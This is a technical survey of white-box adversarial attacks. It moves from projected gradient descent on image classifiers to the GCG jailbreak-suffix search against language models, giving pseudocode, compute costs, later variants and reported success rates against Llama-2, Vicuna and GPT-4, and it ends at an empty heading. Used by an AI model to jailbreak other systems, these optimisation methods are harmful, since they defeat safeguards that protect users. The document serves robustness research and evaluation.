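# Gradient-based token and embedding-space attacks as the default white-box robustness test for language models

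## What a strong default attack provides, and what language models change

A robustness test measures how a machine-learning model behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail. Much of what researchers know about such tests comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label, and an image altered this way is called an adversarial example. The same kind of test now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Developers train these models to withhold certain outputs, and other people look for text that gets the models to produce them anyway.

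Image classifiers have had a standard robustness test that takes little compute since 2017. The evaluator runs a short optimisation procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD), and if it fails to fool the classifier, that is some evidence that the classifier is robust. It is much less clear that language models have an equivalent. One family of candidates uses gradients to search for adversarial text, and the best known of these is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from 2023. Another family optimises the vectors that a language model computes with instead of text. Judging either family requires knowing what PGD provides and why researchers needed several years to learn when to trust it.

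### Projected gradient descent on images

Every such test assumes a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The tests usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can use the model's weights, internal states and gradients. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker, because robustness to someone with full access implies robustness to someone with less, but not the reverse.

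Image researchers settled on limiting the attacker to small perturbations. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change that small should not change the correct label, so any new answer from the classifier is an error. The limit is not meant to describe real attackers. Carlini and colleagues call it highly restrictive but defend robustness under it as a necessary condition, because a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

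The attack that became standard within this limit is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps and $y$ the correct label. The loss $L$ measures how badly the classifier with weights $\theta$ does on that altered image. The sign function keeps only the direction of the loss gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$ to the nearest allowed value.

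If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the limit is 8/255 (about 0.031), it may end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. With a step of 2/255 (about 0.008) and a gradient that is positive every time, the pixel moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and 0.531, reaching the limit in four steps. A fifth step would carry it to 0.539, so the projection puts it back at 0.531. If the gradient turns negative, the pixel moves back down. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and PGD moves all of them at once, usually from a random starting point inside the allowed set.

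Mądry and colleagues used this limit and step size, with seven steps, to train a classifier on its own adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and to 45.8% under twenty.

### What a failed run is worth

An attack can establish only a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability. Let $V$ be the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. If an attack finds such a perturbation for 40 images in 100, $V$ is at least 40%. The attack may have missed perturbations for the other 60, so its failure on those images doesn't show that they are robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states this result as an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every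 allowed perturbation. An upper bound on vulnerability requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no harmful perturbation exists within the limit. Certificates often understate robustness badly, and most methods for producing them do not scale to large models.

A failed attack can still be evidence that a defence works, and the evidence is stronger when the attack reliably breaks defences that don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of new defences are worthless, and that an attack breaks 99% of the worthless ones and none of the sound ones. If the attack fails against a new defence, the probability that the defence is worthless drops from 90% to about 8%. If the attack breaks only half of worthless defences, the same failure lowers that probability only to about 82%.

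PGD had a good record against classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box attacks could generally break undefended classifiers completely, whatever their size. Even a one-step forerunner of PGD cut an ordinary network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4% in tests by Mądry and colleagues.

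PGD also grew stronger with more computation, up to a point. Against the adversarially trained digit network, 40 steps from one starting point left 93.2% accuracy, and 100 steps from each of 20 starting points left 89.3%. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Based on experiments with two datasets, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. To check that an attack has stopped improving, Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate stays the same.

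It also helped that PGD has few settings (step size, number of steps and number of restarts), so an evaluator can make fewer mistakes. A working attack has to succeed at ε = 0.5, because it can turn every image the same uniform grey, leaving any classifier to guess. If the measured accuracy stays above chance at that limit, the attack is at fault.

### Gradient masking, adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

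The evidence turned out to be conditional on the gradients being useful. Gradient masking is the name for a defence that makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how little it takes. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

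$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the classifier makes the same decisions on every image and is exactly as vulnerable as before. But $p_y$ is now so close to 1, and the other probabilities so close to 0, that the computer rounds the whole expression to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. One published CIFAR-10 defence behaved this way. Its accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under a PGD variant with the usual loss, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

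Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient exploded or vanished. Athalye and colleagues replaced the operation responsible with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

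They also listed symptoms, which became the field's sanity checks. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attack without gradients beats one with them, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Something is also wrong if raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate, or if an attack with no limit succeeds less than 100% of the time.

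Evaluators responded with adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against the particular defence under test, but these could also fail to expose a weak defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, although the developers of almost all of them had run adaptive evaluations. One defence kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which makes the loss flat in places with sudden jumps between them. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. Even with 400 steps instead of 40, PGD found adversarial examples only by luck. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

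In the same year, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, an automated test that runs a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One of these uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Accuracy under the ensemble was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One defence had 89.48% accuracy under the PGD version with the usual loss but 0.00% under the full ensemble. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new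 defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD with random restarts as the reference attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Croce and colleagues exclude models from the leaderboard if they have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying. AutoAttack's reliability therefore depends on this restriction as well as on the attack itself.

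AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of newer defences. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that pairs every real class with a dummy class and trains the network to assign adversarial images to the dummy. The classifier then maps the dummy class back to the correct label. AutoAttack pushes images away from the true class, and they land in the dummy class. Measured robustness was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both classes.

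*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors catch nearly all the images it produces. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a detector that catches standard attacks may miss an adaptive one, as Tramèr and colleagues found with defences of this type. But it does raise a fair question about what a given limit is supposed to represent.

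### Requirements for a default attack

A default attack, then, is a standard attack that evaluators run on every defence and that is strong enough for its failure to carry evidence. The experience with images suggests what it has to offer:

1. It breaks undefended models almost every time.
2. Its success rate rises with more computation and then levels off, so that an evaluator can tell when to stop.
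3. It is cheap, and its few settings stay the same from one defence to the next.
4. There is some condition under which it must succeed, so that an evaluator can catch a faulty attack.
5. It respects a stated limit on the attacker, and a failure within that limit matters to someone.
6. A program can check exactly whether it has succeeded.
7. Evaluators know which kinds of defence defeat it without being robust, and use adaptive attacks on those.

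PGD worked well apart from its blind spots, and AutoAttack fixed many of those. Even so, a default attack never replaced adaptive attacks for images. It eliminated bad defences with little effort and made the rest comparable.

### What changes with language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary that are usually word pieces. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it at the model's input. From the embeddings the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it builds its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

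$$f_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, \dots, y_1, x)$$

Most of the literature studies two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection diverts a model from its task by inserting instructions into its input, either directly or inside material, such as a web page, that the model processes for a user. Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. To decide whether an answer counts as a success, they use a judge, which can be a simple rule but is more often another language model.

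Schwinn and colleagues compare robustness research in the two settings point by point:

| | Image classifiers and similar models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clear, such as a wrong label | Robustness entangled with alignment |
| Attacks | Generally reliable | Currently weak |
| Datasets | Standardised | Entangled notions of harm |
| Access | Generally white-box, open source | Often black-box, proprietary |
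| Limit on the attacker | Tractable but incomplete | None |
| Evaluation framework | Standardised | Varies between papers |

Default attacks are harder to build for language models mainly because text is discrete. A pixel value can change slightly and remain valid, but an embedding shifted slightly along a gradient generally matches no token, so no text can produce it. The attacker has to choose among whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10<sup>90</sup> different sequences of 20 tokens. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, cites this discreteness and token-by-token generation as the reasons the framework from vision does not carry over directly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and describe discrete optimisation against language models as close to random search in efficiency. They add that human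 experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, whereas the reverse is true for images.

An attack on an image classifier has to keep the altered image close to the original, because otherwise the correct label may change too. If the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Attacks on language models don't need this limit. A forbidden output is forbidden whatever the prompt was, so any text is a legitimate attack. Rando and colleagues point out that this allows trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplies.

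Without a limit on perturbation size, evaluators also lose their best sanity check. With images, they could remove the limit and insist on 100% success, because the attack could then turn any image into a grey square. With language models the limit is already gone, and Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks typically stay well below 100% even on undefended models. An evaluator can give the attack more tokens to work with, but no known number of tokens guarantees success. A low ASR might therefore mean a robust model or a poor search, and the evaluator can't tell which from the ASR alone.

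Finally, success has no exact definition for language models. An image classifier's output can be checked against a known label, but people disagree about which answers are harmful. Using a language model as the judge is cheap, but its judgements are often wrong. The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that current judges did no better than chance on average under the conditions attacks create. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten, an attack that never works still scores an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10%. A measured ASR, which gives a lower bound on vulnerability for image classifiers, does so for language models only as far as the judge is right about the successes. Models also give unsafe answers without being attacked, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the rate of unsafe answers to unmodified prompts alongside the rate under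 attack.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing attacks on narrower tasks. Schwinn and colleagues suggest goals that need no judge, such as raising the probability of a fixed harmless sentence. They also propose training a model to withhold a key unless a particular hidden input appears. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has failed as a search. They concede that such puzzles are less realistic, and that progress on them may be weak evidence about systems with input filters, output filters and monitoring around the model.

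## How GCG searches for adversarial tokens

GCG uses the gradient to pick token replacements that might help, runs the model on several hundred of them, and keeps the one that works best. This differs from PGD, which steps along the gradient. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as an automatic alternative to manually written jailbreaks.

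The attacker appends a suffix, a short run of tokens, to a request and may change only the suffix, not the request or the formatting that chat software adds around a user's message. The attacker also chooses a target string that the model's answer should begin with. In a harmless test, the request could be "Describe the sea" and the target "The kettle is blue". Jailbreak researchers usually choose a target that agrees to the request, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

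GCG then tries to minimise the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model produces the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log f_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f_\theta(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $x$ is all the fixed text, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the target. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the target a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 if the probability is 50%.

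### One step of the search

The choice of a token can take the form of a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, the table whose rows are the embeddings of all tokens, picks out the row for that token. The result is the same as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not. So the attacker can compute how the loss would respond if any entry of the one-hot vector increased slightly:

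$$G_{i,w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,w}} = \langle g_i, E_w \rangle$$

In this formula, $e_{i,w}$ is the entry for token $w$ in the one-hot vector at suffix position $i$, $E_w$ is the embedding of $w$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding at position $i$. A strongly negative score suggests that putting token $w$ at position $i$ would lower the loss. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of every token at every position.

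With the original settings, the whole attack is short:

```
s = initial suffix of 20 tokens
repeat 500 times:
    G = gradient of loss(s) with respect to the one-hot vectors
    for each position i:
        shortlist[i] = the 256 tokens with the most negative G[i]
    batch = empty list
    repeat 512 times:
        i = random position
        w = random token from shortlist[i]
        add to batch: s with the token at position i replaced by w
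    s = the suffix in batch with the lowest loss
return s
```

GCG runs the model on all 512 candidates in the batch and picks the one with the lowest loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, which can be inexact because this last choice depends on the true loss rather than the gradient.

The search is greedy because it carries only the best candidate forward at each step. The algorithm replaces the current suffix with that candidate without comparing their losses, so the loss can rise between steps. An evaluator should therefore save the best suffix of the run as well as the last one.

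### What a run costs

A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists contain 5,120 of these, or 0.8%, and GCG tries at most 512 per step, or one in 1,250 of the possible swaps. Trying all 640,000 in a single step would take more forward passes than GCG uses in a complete run.

A complete run makes 512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations. These forward passes take up most of the time, according to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), because the gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster-GCG* that GCG wasted about 6% of its evaluations on suffixes it had already tried.

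Twenty steps of PGD on an image take twenty forward and twenty backward passes, and each step can change every pixel. GCG changes one token per step, so 500 steps allow an average of 25 changes per position. Its 256,000 evaluations cover about one in 10<sup>85</sup> of the roughly 10<sup>90</sup> possible suffixes, so the search can succeed only if good suffixes are plentiful or if each step leads towards them.

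GCG also swaps only one token at a time, so it cannot test a pair of replacements that may lower the loss together even though each raises it alone. A suffix has about 190 billion possible double swaps, far too many to check.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

A gradient describes what happens to the loss when the input changes by a tiny amount. PGD respects this by taking small steps. GCG has to replace one token's embedding with another's, and the two may lie far apart. If $v_i$ is the current embedding at position $i$, the loss after the swap is

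$$\mathcal{L}(s_{i \to w}) = \mathcal{L}(s) + \langle g_i, E_w - v_i \rangle + r$$

The middle term is the first-order estimate, which treats the loss as linear. It equals $G_{i,w}$ minus a constant shared by all candidates at that position, so ranking tokens by $G_{i,w}$ gives the same order. The remainder $r$ is the error from ignoring curvature, which is negligible for very short moves but can be larger than the estimate for long ones.

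A toy example with one-dimensional embeddings shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the loss at some position is $1 + (v-1)^2$ and the current token's embedding is $v = 0$. The loss is then 2 and its slope is −2. The attacker considers two replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Token B | 3 | −6 | +3 | 5 |

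The gradient ranks B first and predicts a loss of −4 for it, which is impossible because a probability would have to exceed 1. The step to B actually overshoots the minimum and lands where the loss is high again. If both tokens are in the batch, the forward pass gives losses of 1 for A and 5 for B, so GCG picks A despite the wrong ranking. But tokens like B can fill the shortlist and keep A out of it.

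*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a related weakness of the estimate in more than one dimension. The score grows with both the length of the jump and how well it lines up with the downhill direction, so a distant token can outrank a closer one that lies in a better direction.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the ranking by comparing predicted and actual changes in loss for tokens within the shortlists. Over 640 samples, the correlation coefficient was 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none. It rose to 0.285 when they penalised candidates for their distance from the current token, which supports the explanation that long jumps cause much of the error.

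That result concerns only the order of tokens already on the shortlist. Other evidence suggests that the shortlist itself is better than a random selection from the vocabulary. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested the same kind of estimate on dense retrievers, which represent queries and passages as vectors for search. The gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but in its top ten 58% of the time. Retrievers have a different loss from chatbots, so the percentages may not carry over.

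Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied the estimate on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They searched for text that strongly activates particular internal features, to learn what those features represent. Among candidates from GCG's shortlist, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranks, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked ones were more often improvements. The gradient is therefore useful for narrowing the vocabulary, but poor at ordering the shortlist. Many helpful tokens to which the model assigned high probability also had very bad gradient ranks, and most of the worst-ranked ones were punctuation and formatting.

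GCG tests a batch of 512 candidates at each step because the gradient is inaccurate, and this testing takes nearly all of its computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that with an accurate gradient, a shortlist of one token would be enough and the attacker could skip testing candidates.

### From HotFlip to GCG

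The one-hot estimate predates attacks on chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it against a character-level classifier that sorted news articles by topic. It estimated the effect of changing character $a$ into character $b$ by subtracting the gradient entry for $a$ from the entry for $b$, so one backward pass replaced a separate forward pass for every possible change. HotFlip combined several changes with a beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions at each step instead of one. It misled the undefended classifier 98% of the time, typically by changing about 4% of the characters.

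Whole words were harder to replace, because changing a word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label. Under rules meant to preserve meaning, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples against a sentiment classifier, 2% of the sentences it could have attacked. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues instead added new tokens to the unchanged text, and searched for one sequence that worked on every input. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The same search worked on GPT-2, an early text generator, with a loss that rewarded a type of output instead of a wrong label. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, but the one-hot estimate converged faster.

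GCG's closest ancestor is *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to find out what language models had learned in training, not to attack them. Hand-written questions were unreliable for this, so AutoPrompt searched for tokens that brought out the knowledge better. With its prompts, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a hand-written prompt. At each step, AutoPrompt took one position in the prompt, shortlisted the tokens with the best gradient scores there, ran the model on each and kept the best.

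GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in spreading its candidates over all positions. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor, but it made a large difference for the same number of forward passes. Su, Nakov and Cardie's analysis of HotFlip suggests a likely reason. A search that commits to one position wastes the whole step if no replacement there helps, and it may pick the same position again.

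### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the attack. It contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, that the model has to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. They attacked the first 100 items in each set individually. They also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. To optimise a shared suffix, GCG sums the gradients and losses over the requests and includes each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones.

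The comparison included AutoPrompt and two methods, GBDA and PEZ, that optimise continuous stand-ins for the tokens. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Attack | Exact string | Individual request | Shared suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
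| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

Making the model output exact strings is the cleanest test of the search, because a program can check the result without a judge. It also shows the clearest difference between GCG and AutoPrompt. On individual requests to Vicuna, the two methods succeed almost equally often, which mostly reflects how easy Vicuna is to attack.

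On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it optimised a separate suffix for each, but one shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests. The shared suffix was the same length, 20 tokens, so the individual searches could in principle have found it. The two sets of requests were different, but a gap this large suggests that for many of the failed requests, a working suffix existed and GCG didn't find it.

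The suffixes also worked on models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see, and this result attracted the most attention in 2023. They optimised suffixes on open models and tried up to four per request on commercial ones. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0%. Longer optimisation did not always help, because past a certain point success on the other models declined even though the loss on the open models kept falling.

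These models are now several generations old, and even for them, measured success rates vary between studies. Li, Guo and colleagues reran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first 100 AdvBench requests and a different judge, and measured a success rate of 38%. Two studies from 2026 that used other samples of requests report 52% and 40% for the same attack and model.

### What the default settings leave out

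Those two studies were about the position of the adversarial tokens, which Zou and colleagues had fixed at the outset. GCG puts these tokens after the request, but the algorithm doesn't require this. The gradient and the loss are just as easy to compute for tokens at the beginning or in the middle.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, optimising the tokens as either a prefix or a suffix. They first tested the tokens in the position they had optimised them for. Then they also tried the same tokens in the other position, and counted a success if either placement worked. GPT-4 was the judge.

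| Model | Prefix, as optimised | Prefix, either placement | Suffix, as optimised | Suffix, either placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

With 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance. The gaps for Qwen and Mistral are larger, and the more effective position differs between the two models, so neither position is a safe default. An evaluator who tested only suffixes would have rated Qwen as more robust than it was. The "either placement" columns are harder to interpret because a second attempt can't lower the score but can raise it, and it gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

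Moving the tokens mattered much more when Eddoubi and colleagues transferred them between models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end. The success rate rose to 73% when a request counted as a success if the tokens worked in either position.

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, inserted five adversarial tokens at every possible position in turn, and ran GCG for 100 steps each time. The best position varied by request and was never the end. There are so many positions that the end would be best only occasionally even if all were equally good. An attack with five tokens and 100 steps is also much weaker than the original. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the end is an especially good position.

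GCG's results also depend on the starting text and on chance. In their feature searches, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts. Runs with the same start typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this kind of instability to GCG's greedy choice, which follows local gradient information and can settle on a poor suffix.

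Greedy selection also discards suffixes that would have worked. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) shows that, for one request to Llama-2, many of the candidates GCG dropped for their higher loss were successful. Its predecessor, *AmpleGCG* (2024), modifies the algorithm to save every candidate. Running GCG once, at one position, and testing only the final suffix can therefore miss successful suffixes that the search already generated.

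## Later token attacks, compared at equal compute

GCG changes one token per step, ranks replacements by an unreliable estimate, and spends nearly all its computation compensating for that estimate's errors. Researchers have since published dozens of attacks meant to do better. Most keep GCG's loop and change one part of it, while a smaller group runs gradient descent on mixtures of tokens instead. The developers of these attacks typically report gains over GCG, but they use different models, requests, judges and compute budgets. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 methods on one task at equal compute, and several that were meant to improve on GCG did worse.

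### Changes to one part of GCG

Probe Sampling reduces the compute needed to test candidates by using a much smaller draft model, such as GPT-2, for most of the evaluations. At each step, the draft model computes the loss of all 512 candidates, and the target model computes it only for a small random subset. The algorithm then compares the two models' rankings of that subset to get an agreement score α, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. Finally, the target model tests the draft model's best (1 − α) × 512 / R candidates, where R is a fixed reduction factor. With α = 0.75 and R = 8, that leaves 16 candidates.

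This cut the time per step on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, according to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. The share of answers without a refusal phrase also rose from 69% to 81%, even though the filter sometimes discards the best candidate. The paper's explanation is that some randomness helps a greedy search. The results depend on the draft model, and with Flan-T5 the success rate was only 57%.

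*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient. Before the attack, the evaluator records the model's internal vectors at a middle layer and the true gradients, then fits a linear map from the vectors to the gradients. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 49.4% of the time against Qwen2.5-3B with true gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. Both differences are within the margin of error, and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times faster with predicted gradients. The speedup would presumably be much smaller with GCG's original settings, because the backward pass is then one of more than 500 passes in each step. The evaluator also has to fit a new map for every model, loss and type of prompt.

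Other attacks try to get more out of the gradient. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, replace the gradient at each step with a running average:

$$\bar{g} \leftarrow \mu \, \bar{g} + (1-\mu) \, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Their attack, MAC, is meant to stop the search from changing direction at every step. They ran it for only 20 steps. With a separate suffix for each request, MAC's success rate on Vicuna was 76.0% at $\mu = 0.6$, against 75.0% for GCG. With a suffix shared between requests, MAC reached 48.6% and GCG 38.1%. Averaging makes more sense in the shared case, because each gradient comes from a different request. But the standard deviations across the five shared-suffix runs were 15 and 9 points, so even the larger gain is uncertain.

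A change to the backward pass itself had a clearer effect. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction $R_m$ to the vector $z_m$ it receives, so that $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$. The gradient therefore flows back along two routes, one that skips the correction and one that passes through it:

$$\nabla_{z_m}\mathcal{L} = \nabla_{z_{m+1}}\mathcal{L} + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial R_m}{\partial z_m}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{z_{m+1}}\mathcal{L}$$

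The true gradient has γ = 1. Li, Guo and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and call the method LSGM. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target string from 54% to 72%. When they weakened the skip route instead, the share dropped to 0%.

They found that the gradients from the two routes point in opposing directions in most blocks, so each partly cancels the other. To see which route matters more, they changed a random token in the prompt, recorded the resulting vectors on each route, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. Vectors from the skip route changed the loss much more. A deliberately wrong gradient can therefore guide token swaps better than the correct one. Combining LSGM with a second change, which uses the model's representations at a middle layer, raised the exact-match rate to 87%.

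*TAO-Attack* changes how the attack uses the gradient to rank tokens, but not the gradient itself. It first keeps only the tokens that lie in a good direction, then samples from them according to how far each would move in that direction.

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-coordinate attack, which changes several tokens per step. It tests single swaps as GCG does, then merges the seven best cumulatively. If the best three swaps change positions 4, 11 and 17, the first three merged candidates change position 4, positions 4 and 11, and all three positions. Testing the merged candidates adds only seven evaluations, and the attack keeps the one with the lowest loss. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, merging swaps raised the success rate from 54% to 72%. The attack will still tend to miss pairs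 of tokens that help only in combination, because it builds on the best single swaps.

Jia and colleagues reached 100% with their full method, but that also included a different target string and a starting suffix taken from another request. Both help against chatbots without improving the search. (They call the full method I-GCG. *Claudini* uses that name for the attack by Li, Guo and colleagues and calls this one MC-GCG.)

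Three more variants matter for the comparison below. MAGIC, from *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), uses the gradient to select promising positions and changes several of them at once, without first testing each swap separately. GCG++ uses the Carlini–Wagner loss instead of the target's log-probability, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains. ACG comes from the company Haize Labs, which advertised it in 2024 as making a leading attack 38 times faster.

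### Projected gradient descent on token mixtures

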